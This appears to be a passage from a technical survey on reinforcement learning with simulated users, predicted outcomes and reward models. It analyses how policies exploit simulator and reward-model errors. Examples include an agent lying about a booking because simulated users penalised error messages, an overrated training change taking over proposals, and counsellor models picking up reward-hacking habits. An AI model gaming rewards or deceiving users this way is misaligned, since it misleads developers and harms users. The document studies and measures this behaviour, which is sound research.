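An unrealistic reply at turn $i$ becomes part of the conversation history, so it can affect the reward at that turn and every later one. The proof therefore weights the error at turn $i$ by $H-i$, the number of turns it can affect. If the error is the same at every turn, the weights for a seven-turn conversation add up to $7 + 6 + \dots + 1 = 28$, and doubling the length of a conversation roughly quadruples the bound.

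This quadratic growth depends on a reward at every turn. Wang and colleagues give a single reward at the end of each conversation in their experiments, so only the last reward term matters and each turn's error counts once. The bound shrinks to $R_{\max}\sum_i \delta_i$. Errors still accumulate, but in proportion to the length of the conversation.

The error $\delta_i$ is an average over the conversations that real users would have with the policy $\pi$. This makes the bound less pessimistic than the simulation lemma, which uses the worst error over all states and actions. But $\delta_i$ also changes whenever the policy does.

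Suppose an assistant helps to edit documents, and the simulated user has the finished document in its prompt. Whenever the assistant asks what the last paragraph should say, the simulated user recites it. Real users can do this only 10% of the time. The error on that question is $|1 - 0.1| + |0 - 0.9| = 1.8$. Suppose it is 0.1 on everything else the assistant might say. If the assistant asks the question in 2% of its turns before training, the average error is

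$$0.02 \cdot 1.8 + 0.98 \cdot 0.1 \approx 0.13.$$

If training raises the share to 80%, the average error becomes $0.8 \cdot 1.8 + 0.2 \cdot 0.1 = 1.46$, about eleven times as large.

A developer who measured the error on old conversations would have put 0.13 into the bound, and the bound would have applied only to the old assistant. Training favours habits that score well in simulation, so errors in the assistant's favour are more likely to grow than errors against it. Measuring the error after training requires new conversations between real users and the trained assistant.

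### Calibrating the simulated user

Wang and colleagues tested whether training against a better user simulator helps. Their policy, Gemma-3-4B-IT, worked with a simulated user to edit a document or solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct played the user, with the finished document or correct answer in its prompt. They also made a calibrated version of the simulator by fine-tuning Qwen beforehand on 16,028 editing conversations and 1,860 mathematics conversations.

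The reward for editing was BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the final document shares with a reference version. For mathematics, the reward depended on whether another language model judged the final answer correct. The table shows means and standard deviations over three runs, with a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, as the test user.

| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Length when editing (thousand tokens) | Mathematics (% correct) |
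|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 2.47 | 82.3 ± 0.6 |
| Fixed past conversations | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 3.09 | 85.0 ± 0.0 |
| Uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 4.00 | 89.3 ± 3.4 |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 2.27 | 91.5 ± 1.3 |

Training with the uncalibrated simulator made the assistant clearly worse at editing and better at mathematics. The average score over the two tasks rose slightly, from 57.3 to 57.7, so the average alone would not have shown the loss in editing. Calibrating the simulator removed that loss, but its other benefits are less certain. In mathematics, the scores of assistants trained with the two simulators differ by 2.2 points, which is less than the spread between runs with the uncalibrated one.

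Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to sycophancy. They describe simulated users that accept wrong answers or reveal the correct one too early, and argue that the policy learns to trick the simulator into giving unearned signals of success. But the reward formula contains no such signal, so a simulated user's praise for a bad edit does not raise the edit's BLEU score.

The simulator can affect the reward only through the conversation. If it reveals parts of the finished document, the assistant can score well by copying them, and will do worse with a user who reveals less. If it accepts a weak draft and ends the conversation, the assistant gets no practice at revising. The longer output is consistent with the assistant having learned to write at length, perhaps because its simulated user did not object. These explanations are guesses, because the scores in the table all come from the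 test user and do not show whether editing improved with the training simulator. The drop is therefore evidence of poor transfer, but it only suggests exploitation.

The success in mathematics is easier to understand, because when a problem has one correct answer, the result depends largely on the assistant's own problem-solving ability. Suh and colleagues likewise found that the choice of simulator made no significant difference to mathematics and coding on WildBench. It mattered most for creative writing, role-play and editing. In editing, for example, much of the information the assistant needs is in the user's head.

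Wang and colleagues calibrated the simulator by fine-tuning it on conversations in which Qwen3-235B played the user, although they describe calibration as aligning the simulator with human behaviour. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final test. The experiment therefore shows that training with a close imitation of the test user works better than training with a poor one, but it provides no direct evidence about people.

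Moreover, Qwen3-235B held those conversations with the assistant before the assistant was trained, and a simulator's error can look too small when measured on such old conversations. Training lasted only 10 steps for mathematics and 20 for editing, so the assistant may not have changed enough for this to matter.

### How agreeable simulated users are

A common explanation for these failures is that language models are too agreeable to simulate people well. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *ODYSSIM* that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it verbose, uniform and excessively agreeable, and that prompting alone does not undo this. They started from models without assistant training and trained them on 21.4 million interactions, including online discussions and conversations with chatbots. On a test of how users react to an agent, their 8-billion-parameter simulator scored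 93.2 for similarity to people, compared with 93.5 for real users.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent, based on GPT-5.5, on a set of service tasks and changed only who played the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. Two smaller Qwen3.5 models lowered its success rate by about 15 and 16 points compared with real people.

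Simulated users can be too difficult as well as too easy, and agreeableness only partly explains why. An easy user might accept mistakes or state every detail clearly at the start, while a difficult one might be critical or confused. Each of these faults would teach an agent something different. If the user volunteers every detail, for example, an agent that never asks questions does as well as one that asks good questions, so training does not favour asking them.

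Making simulated users more critical is not a general solution either. In the booking experiment, lying earned more reward because the simulated users reacted harshly to an error message. Real users may well be annoyed by such a message, but they would be angrier to find at the airport that they had no ticket. A simulator that models the annoyance but not the later anger rewards deception, because it penalizes the error message and not the missing ticket.

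People can also be dissatisfied without saying so. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to label difficult behaviour in conversations where real users had recorded their private thoughts. The most common kind, at about 41% of the labelled cases, was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. A polite simulated user may therefore sound realistic but be a poor guide to whether a real user would be satisfied.

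Phan and colleagues trained their own simulator, MIMESIS, to show 13 such behaviours, including changing the requirements partway through and refusing to answer questions. On the service tasks, success rates with MIMESIS differed from those with real people by about 7 points on average across difficulty levels, compared with 19 points for GPT-5.5. A judge could still easily tell its conversations from human ones, with accuracy almost 39 points from chance.

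A simulator can also hack its own reward during training. Zhou and colleagues report that this happened when they used language-model judges to reward human-like behaviour, and that purpose-built detectors reduced it. Early in the training of MIMESIS, the larger model described its assigned behaviour instead of acting it out in 41% of conversations, for instance by announcing that a frustrated customer was about to speak. Phan and colleagues halved the reward when this happened, and the problem largely disappeared within 50 steps.

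They then trained agents based on Qwen3-8B with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the user, and tested them with nine other simulators. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better than the one trained with GPT-5.5 on all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. This suggests that what it learned was less specific to the simulator it trained with. But all nine simulators were language models, and in the experiment by Suh and colleagues, a 12-point gain with unfamiliar simulators came with no measurable benefit to people.

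## Training on predicted results that can be checked by execution

When the policy writes code or designs an experiment, a developer can run it and compare the real score with the simulator's prediction. Several groups trained policies on such predictions in 2026, and some also measured the real scores for comparison.

### A simulator for machine-learning competitions

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) call their method World Model RL, or WMRL. Their policy is an agent that writes programs for machine-learning competitions on Kaggle, with up to four attempts at each. The true score is the program's percentile on the competition's real leaderboard, and a program that crashes earns nothing.

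For most of training, a simulator predicts this score. The simulator is a frozen copy of the agent's starting model, Qwen3.5 with 4 or 9 billion parameters. It reads the task and the program and makes eight separate checks, such as whether files are missing or the run would exceed the time limit. A predicted failure caps the score. If the program passes, a check of the solution's quality sets the score.

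Under its prompt, the simulator should pass a program unless it can identify a line that is certain to fail. This is a sensible default because most submissions run, but a program with a hidden bug will often get the same score as a working one. If elaborate programs score higher on the quality check and also crash more often, training could favour them because the simulator misses many of their crashes.

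### Why longer training does not remove the bias

In the notation introduced earlier, a predicted score is the real score plus a bias $b$ and random noise. Yang and colleagues work out how far each error can hold training back. Let $J^\star$ be the best average score the policy could reach and $\Delta_0$ its distance from that score at the start. After $T$ updates of size $\alpha$ on predicted scores alone, they prove that

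$$J^\star - \mathbb{E}[J(\theta_T)] \le \left(1-\frac{\alpha\mu}{4}\right)^T \Delta_0 + \frac{32M^2}{\mu}B^2 + \frac{4L\alpha}{\mu}V.$$

Here $B$ is the largest bias on any output, and $V$, which grows with the noise, is the variance of the update from one group of simulator-graded outputs. $M$ bounds how strongly a single output can affect the parameters, and $L$ and $\mu$ describe the shape of the true objective.

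More training shrinks the first term, and smaller updates shrink the last. The middle term contains neither $T$ nor $\alpha$, so neither change reduces it.

This upper limit on the loss is often loose. Like the worst-case error $\delta$ in the simulation lemma, $B$ is a maximum, so one badly overrated program is enough to make the limit uninformative. If $M^2/\mu$ is 1, a maximum bias of 0.1 allows a shortfall of 0.32, and a maximum bias of 0.18 allows a shortfall greater than the score's whole range of 1. The proof also makes a strong assumption for a language model, which is that the true objective is flat only at its best value, so training can't get stuck elsewhere.

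### What a monotone correction can and cannot fix

In each training step, the agent writes a group of eight programs for each of eight tasks. To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues also grade about 10% of the groups by real execution, with at least one group per step. Each resulting pair of predicted and real scores is an anchor outcome.

They use the pairs to fit a function $f$ that converts predicted scores into corrected ones. The fit minimizes the squared difference between $f(\hat r)$ and the real score $r$, with $f$ constrained to be monotone (never decreasing as the predicted score rises). They first fit $f$ after collecting 200 pairs and refit it after every 64 new ones, so it can follow changes in the simulator's errors.

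This correction works well when the simulator ranks programs correctly but gets the gaps between their scores wrong. Suppose it predicts 0 for programs worth 0, 0.3 for programs worth 0.5, and 0.9 for programs worth 0.9. A cautious policy always writes programs worth 0.5. A risky policy writes a program worth 0.9 half the time and a program worth 0 otherwise, so its true average is 0.45. The simulator also gives the risky policy an average of 0.45, but it gives the cautious policy only 0.3. Converting predictions of 0.3 to 0.5 correctly ranks the cautious policy above the risky one.

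A monotone function $f$ can't rank two programs correctly when the simulator gives the worse one the higher score. If $\hat r_1 > \hat r_2$, then $f(\hat r_1) \ge f(\hat r_2)$, so at best $f$ gives both programs the same score. Suppose programs with predicted scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 really earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 on average, perhaps because the most elaborate programs get the highest predictions but crash. With equal numbers of each, the best monotone fit gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Training then favours neither the crashing programs nor those worth 0.5, and the crashing programs still score higher than those worth 0.2.

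Even this flattening can fail, because Yang and colleagues fit one function to the pairs from all tasks, while GRPO compares programs only within a task. These invented numbers show the problem:

| Task and program | Predicted | Real | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, program A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Easy task, program B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Hard task, program C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Hard task, program D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

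The simulator predicts a higher score for the worse program in each task. But when the two tasks are combined, higher predictions go with higher real scores on average, so the best monotone fit corrects neither mistake.

Yang and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the bias term shrinks towards zero as real results accumulate. The proof assumes that the simulator's average score for a program is a non-decreasing function of its real score. This rules out a simulator that systematically scores worse programs above better ones, so the guarantee doesn't cover the errors that a monotone function can't repair.

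### Giving real results more weight

WMRL also gives the anchor groups extra weight in each update, because their scores contain no simulator noise. For independent estimates of the same quantity, weights in inverse proportion to the variances produce the least noisy average. Yang and colleagues approximate the weight of an anchor group, relative to a simulator-graded one, by

$$\rho = 1 + \frac{\hat\eta^2}{\hat\eta_{\text{cal}}^2},$$

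where $\hat\eta^2$ is the recent average squared difference between corrected and real scores, and $\hat\eta_{\text{cal}}^2$ is the same quantity at the end of a warm-up period. The weight is therefore 2 at the end of the warm-up and rises if the simulator gets worse. Ranking errors that survive the monotone correction also increase $\hat\eta^2$, so the weighting offers some protection against them.

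Yang and colleagues say that if the predictions become useless, the method falls back towards ordinary training on real results. But they also cap the anchor group's weight at 4 for stability. With one anchor group among eight, real results then make up $4/(4+7)$, or 36%, of the total weight, and the unreliable predictions make up the rest.

### Results with and without the corrections

Yang and colleagues tested the trained agents by running their programs on 14 competitions from the MLE-Dojo collection and 60 tasks from the DSBench collection. None of the test tasks appeared in training. The table gives average leaderboard percentiles.

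| Training | MLE-Dojo, 4B | DSBench, 4B | MLE-Dojo, 9B | DSBench, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 17.1 | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real execution only | 15.2 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Simulator only | 12.9 | 23.1 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Both, uncorrected | 13.5 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Both, with weighting | 14.9 | 26.2 | 18.0 | 31.2 |
| Both, with monotone correction | 15.7 | 28.1 | 19.4 | 31.7 |
| Both, with both corrections | 16.4 | 28.8 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

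Training on the simulator alone achieved 56 to 71% of the improvement from training on real execution, using less than a third of the computing time. Much of what the policy learned therefore carried over to real execution, even with no correction. The remaining gap could come from the policy exploiting simulator errors, from noise, or from the simulator missing real differences between programs. Yang and colleagues compare final real scores but don't track predicted and real scores through training, so their results can't separate these causes.

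Adding real groups without any correction improved results by only 0.6 to 2.2 points over the simulator alone. The monotone correction added another 2.2 to 2.8 points, and the weighting by itself added 0.9 to 1.7. The monotone correction helped even though it can't reverse a ranking, so the simulator's scale was evidently distorted in a way that mattered.

More surprisingly, the corrected method beat training on real execution in all four columns. According to the theory, eight groups with real scores should give a better update than one real group and seven simulated ones. Some of the difference may be luck, because the averages cover eight attempts at each task but not repeated training runs. Predicted scores may also give partial credit where a real run gives none. A test with a simulated robot arm fits that explanation. Real attempts returned only success or failure, while a learned model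 scored the progress visible in images of each attempt. Training on the learned score alone gave a success rate of 39.2%, slightly above the 38.3% from real outcomes, and combining the two gave 41.2%.

### Predictions that became worse than guessing

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* compared predicted and real results as training went on. In its method, LM2LM, the policy (Qwen3.8-27B) proposes changes to the recipe for training a small language model, such as a different learning-rate schedule. The simulator (GPT-6-sol) predicts how much each change would improve the small model. Testing every proposal for real would have taken about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

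The simulator's prompt contains records of 100 real experiments. In one version of training, these records never changed. In the other, the developers paused after steps 16, 40 and 64, ran some of the policy's highest-rated new proposals, and added the results to the records. They repeated this a fourth time when they extended training from 96 to 128 steps. At several points they also ran four proposals for each of 60 test situations, using tasks that appeared in neither the policy's training nor the simulator's records.

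| Agreement between predicted and real results | Fixed records, step 16 | Fixed records, step 128 | Updated records, step 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of proposals in the right order | 72% | 37% | 61% |
| Proposals on the right side of their group's average | 78% | 43% | 62% |
| Favoured proposals that were really below average | 18% | 55% | between 30% and 36% |

With fixed records, the cosine similarity between predicted and real advantages fell from 0.69 to −0.42. This measure is 1 when the advantages point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The negative value means that the updates were by then pushing the policy, on balance, away from better proposals. The predicted rewards also became much higher than the real ones after step 64.

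Chance explains little of the 35-point drop after step 16. At that step the two versions still had the same records, yet their figures for the right side of the average were 78% and 68%. This 10-point gap gives some idea of how much separate runs differ.

The policies in the two versions also wrote different proposals, and one version's proposals might have been harder to judge. To rule this out, the developers scored the same proposals with both sets of records. For the proposals at step 128, the simulator ordered 44% of pairs correctly with the original records and 61% with the updated ones.

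### One overrated change

The developers traced part of the failure to a single change for NanoChat, a family of small models. The change altered how much text a model processed between parameter updates, and the original records contained no example of it. The simulator gave it a reward of +0.7 to +1.25, where zero means no improvement, but its real reward in the test situations averaged about −1.46.

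With fixed records, the change grew from about 30% of the policy's NanoChat proposals to 79% by step 64. In the other version, the first round of real experiments included seven proposals with this change, five of which made the model worse. The simulator then predicted a reward of −1.66. The policy responded slowly, and the change peaked at 45% of NanoChat proposals before falling to 8%.

By step 96, the policy with fixed records was hardly better on NanoChat than the untrained model. Its proposals made the small models worse by an average of 10.84 thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text, compared with 11.28 before training and 1.89 for the policy with updated records. The result with fixed records is close to pure simulator exploitation, because the policy had moved towards a change that the simulator overrated while its real results had barely improved.

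The simulator's prompt lists the settings that a proposal changes but omits the policy's arguments for them, so those arguments did not cause this mistake. The policy gained by choosing an action that the simulator overrated, as happened with the blinded simulator that overrated expensive televisions.

The same process works well when the simulator is right. For another model family, OLMo-3, the simulator gave high rewards to proposals that used a certain optimizer, and the policy raised that optimizer's share of its OLMo-3 proposals from 7% to 78%. In real tests, 93% of the proposals with this optimizer improved the model. The reward would have risen and the proposals would have narrowed in much the same way whether the simulator was right or wrong, so only by doing real runs could researchers distinguish a discovery from an exploit.

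### Which results to check

Across the autoregressive (AR) model families, which predict text one piece at a time, the version with updated experiment records did best. Its proposals improved the small models by an average of 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte, while the untrained policy's proposals made them worse by 7.94. A version that had the same number of real experiments from the start, but never updated them, reached 14.76. The policy therefore still learned from fixed records, even though the feedback had serious local errors.

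How the developers chose the proposals to run mattered more. Picking them at random in each round, instead of taking the highest-rated ones, gave a final average of 10.84, lower than the version with no updates. Random selection missed the overrated NanoChat change in the first round, and that change grew to 80% of NanoChat proposals before the second round corrected the error.

Random selection also added a misleading success. One change to how OLMo models process text happened to improve results on its training task by 1.43%. With this result in its prompt, the simulator began to reward the change on other tasks. The change eventually accounted for 53% of the policy's OLMo proposals in the test situations, where it made results worse on average. The recorded result was accurate, but the simulator generalized too far from one experiment. Selecting the highest-rated proposals would not necessarily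 prevent this, though it does direct real experiments to the kinds of proposals the policy is about to favor.

LM2LM's results show that a simulator can start with 72% accuracy on pairs and become actively misleading within 128 steps. They don't imply that WMRL's simulator-only training went wrong in the same way, because the two setups differed. WMRL used a KL penalty, for example, while LM2LM did not, and the policies had very different choices to make.

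### Predicting the winner instead of the run

Lee and colleagues argue that an agent choosing between two programs only needs to predict which would do better, so it shouldn't predict each program's results. Their World Reward Model reads the task and both programs and directly gives the probability that each would do better. They trained one, called ForeCritic, on 5,000 pairs of programs with known real results.

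On 12,438 other pairs, ForeCritic picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 53 to 62% for general-purpose language models. Its accuracy fell to 71.5% on pairs in which both programs were new to it.

Part of the argument for this approach is that a predicted run contains no new evidence. The simulator computes it from the same task and code, so choosing by predicted runs can never beat the best possible direct choice. This reasoning applies to ideal predictors, and a real model may still choose better after thinking through what the code would do. In Lee and colleagues' test, however, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B only from 52.8% to 53.1%.

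They also show how a simulator can describe runs well and still rank them wrongly. Suppose program 1 succeeds 80% of the time and program 2 only 30%. Each run produces a log with one line for the result and ten lines about progress. Each line contains either a 1 or a 0, and progress lines contain a 1 in 10% of cases for program 1 and 90% for program 2. A very simple simulator has to use the same probability for all eleven lines of a program's log. The values that best fit the logs are

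$$\frac{0.8+10\cdot 0.1}{11}\approx 0.16 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.3+10\cdot 0.9}{11}\approx 0.85.$$

The simulator then predicts that program 2 will succeed far more often, and picks the worse program every time. A language model can treat different lines differently, so it might not make this exact mistake, but the example shows why accuracy on a whole simulated account can be a poor guide to accuracy on the part that sets the reward.

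Lee and colleagues used ForeCritic to guide agents that search for good programs, without training the agents. In two of the three agents, it replaced all real runs before the final submission. Average task time fell by a factor of 4.4 in one and 7.5 in the other, and average scores stayed within 0.01 of the originals. With a selector that was right on 56% of pairs, the average scores fell from 0.600 to 0.499 and from 0.616 to 0.484. These averages are hard to interpret because they come from one run on each of ten tasks and mix seven measures where higher is better with three where lower is better.

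The experiments therefore don't show predicted and real performance diverging during training. On 91 pairs of new programs from one of the agents, ForeCritic was right 70.3% of the time, so some of its accuracy may be specific to the kind of programs it learned from. A policy trained to get high scores from ForeCritic could write programs that differ much more from that kind. Direct prediction removes errors in the simulated run, but a policy can still exploit the learned score.

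### Simulated tools compared with real ones

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained language models to simulate the tools and computer systems that agents use. An agent sends a command or a search query, and the simulator writes the response. The team trained one agent with a simulated search engine and another with a live one, then tested both on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that require collecting information from the real web into tables.

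In this case, training on simulated search responses improved real performance more than training on real ones did. After 60 training steps, the agent trained in simulation scored 50.3 and the agent trained on the live search engine scored 45.6, both up from 34.0. The score is item-level F1, which combines the share of required table entries the agent provided with the share of its entries that were correct.

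The two agents learned to open different numbers of pages. The Qwen Team had told the simulator to keep full answers out of the short summaries in its search results, so the agent trained with it had to open pages to find them. That agent went from opening about 2.5 pages per task to 4. The other agent saw real summaries, which often contained enough information, and it dropped to 1.5. Opening more pages was a response to an artificial feature of the simulation, but it happened to suit tasks that reward complete tables. On quick factual questions, it might only waste time.

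Results were weaker when the simulator had no special instructions. After simulated training, the agent's score fell from 32.4 to 31.5 on Tool Decathlon, a test of multi-step work with real software, and rose from 21.5 to 24.6 on MCPMark, a similar test. Instructions that made the simulator introduce errors and hold back partial results raised the two scores to 36.1 and 33.8. These instructions also included the final state the task required, so the improvement may come partly from the simulator having better information and not just from harder practice.

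Tests in real environments show that the agents learned something useful outside the simulation. The Qwen Team concluded from these tests that the agents were not exploiting quirks of the simulator, but some of the gain in simulation could still have come from those quirks. The small drop on Tool Decathlon could reflect exploitation, unrealistic practice or chance. Checking whether predicted and real performance diverged would require both scores for the same agent at several points in training.

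### Simulated social outcomes

A developer can't run a program to find out how a plan would affect a group of people. In *SocioHack* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on social outcomes that another language model, Gemini-3-flash, simulated in 72 environments. They had to check indirectly whether the trained model was gaming the simulator.

One check tested whether the policy model could predict what the simulator would reward. Across 441 pairs of plans, it picked the one the simulator preferred 53.7% of the time. If the pairs are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 58%, so the result is consistent with guessing. This is some evidence that the policy doesn't deliberately write what it expects the simulator to reward.

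A policy's failure to predict the simulator's errors is weak evidence against exploitation, because a policy can exploit errors that it can't predict, as the Doom controller did. Suppose the simulator overrates plans that set a deadline on a Tuesday, for no reason anyone could guess. A policy asked to compare two plans would not know that the Tuesday plan scores higher, but training would still make such plans more common once the policy happened to produce a few.

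Low agreement between the policy and the simulator is also weak evidence about the simulator's accuracy. If each identified the better plan 64% of the time and they made their mistakes independently, they would agree on $0.64^2 + 0.36^2$, or about 54%, of pairs. They would also agree on 54% of pairs if the simulator were always right and the policy were right 54% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

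Annotators also checked the readings of what the policy had done, accepting 89.8% overall and 85.9% of those where actions were recorded. This is evidence that the policy's actions were read correctly from its text, but it doesn't test the predicted consequences of those actions. A simulator can correctly record that a landlord offered tenants a discount and still wrongly predict whether they will stay.

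About one in seven readings with recorded actions failed the check. These errors would matter most for training if they were concentrated among the plans with the highest rewards. The average acceptance rate does not show whether they were, but comparing the rates for high-scoring and low-scoring plans, before and after training, would help.

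## Comparison with reward-model overoptimization

Most experience with training a language model against a flawed predictor comes from reward models, which score an answer directly. A policy trained against a reward model often improves at first and then gets worse while its score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization, and they have measured it far more thoroughly than simulator exploitation.

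### A gold score that rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human raters because tracing this curve with human ratings would have been expensive. They used the gold model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, and optimized a policy against each proxy. They then checked the results with the gold model.

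They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Let $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. The gold scores then fit two formulas:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

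Here $R$ is the average gold score, set to zero for the initial policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects the early improvement, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly further optimization reduces it. Both can depend on the proxy's size and training data.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The gold score has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ with a value of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which is a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 answers. Drawing 60,000 answers, more than forty times as many, raises the divergence to 10 and lowers the gold score to about 1.16.

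Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. This is mildly reassuring about more capable policies, but Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and considered both models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

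Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, because they slow the improvement without reversing it.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty kept the policy from drifting as far, much as ending training early would, but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that periodically resetting the penalty's reference model gave a higher true reward than a single stage of training, although in theory resets should only weaken the penalty.

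### What later work changed

The same pattern appears with other kinds of reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from written grading criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

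True performance can also fall from the beginning of training, so a small KL divergence does not show that a policy is still safe to optimize. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out examples dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers contained more citations and legal jargon.

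More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score best-of-n could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises that score by only about 40%. The result doesn't transfer directly to consequence simulators, which get much of their knowledge from general text instead of comparisons.

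Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high reward and almost no divergence from the starting model, but are no more useful than that model.

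Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$, so that one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 0.5% of the time raises its average reward by at least 5, with a KL divergence of only about 0.04. A policy that gives answers with errors above 100,000 just 0.005% of the time also raises its average reward by at least 5, with a divergence of about 0.0006. If the chance of an error above $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, the first policy would have a divergence of about 5.

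*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes penalizing Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence, which gives more weight to sharp increases in the probability of rare outputs. One version, $\log \sum_y \pi(y)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, is about 3.3 for both heavy-tailed policies in the example, so moving to rarer and more extreme errors no longer reduces the penalty. In the paper's experiments, Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did.

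Kwa and colleagues prove only that these harmful policies exist, and the scores of the two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. The extreme case is also impossible for many consequence simulators, because their outputs, such as success probabilities or leaderboard percentiles, have a fixed maximum. A policy can still exploit these simulators in the ordinary way, by making a moderate error very common.

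For best-of-n, it also matters whether errors vary more among bad answers than among good ones. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that if they do, even normally distributed errors can eventually make the selected answer worse than a random one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when wrong answers begin to win. If scores are normally distributed, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ for correct and wrong answers and standard deviations $\sigma_c < \sigma_w$, this happens around

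$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With means 1 apart and standard deviations 0.25 apart, $n^\star$ is about 3,000. With standard deviations 0.4 apart, it is only 23.

Such failures were uncommon when Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on pools of 32 answers per prompt, and all of them were in code generation. A separate failure involved a reward model that saw mathematics answers without the questions. It did best at $n = 4$, and its accuracy then fell by 6 points by $n = 256$. Accuracy did not drop significantly when a placeholder replaced the question, so the unfamiliar format probably mattered more than the missing information. A developer who blinds a simulator by removing the policy's words from its prompt could cause a similar problem.

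### Penalties that change during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, studied the habits that a policy learns from a reward model. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to counsel patients and to write stories. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In one version of training, another language model read a sample of outputs every five steps and described bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward. A judge then checked every new output for these habits, and the output's reward was reduced by 0.5 for each habit found.

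| Task and benchmark scale | Reward model only, best | Reward model only, step 200 | With penalties, best | With penalties, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1–6) | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing (0–100) | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The counsellor also asked several questions at once, offered either/or choices, repeated patients' words at length and explained techniques that nobody had asked about. Over 90% of its replies showed at least one of the 20 habits on the final list. In creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Stories also continued into sentimental epilogues, and villains changed sides after a short speech.

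Baldo and colleagues then tried longer conversations. A language model played the patient, and the policy wrote up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far. They thought the reward model might penalize repetition once its input included the policy's earlier replies. But benchmark scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing, and the policy again showed some of the same habits.

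The experiment shows only that adding a simulated person does not fix a reward model that still sets the score. The simulated patient supplied the conversation, but the reward did not depend on whether the patient got better, so the result does not show that simulated consequences fail to prevent gaming.

Retraining the reward model didn't solve the problem either. Baldo and colleagues supplemented the original 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 aimed at the known habits. The policy still overoptimized the new reward model, mostly through different habits, although stacked questions came back. The two reward models had nearly identical test accuracy, 78.5% and 78.6%.

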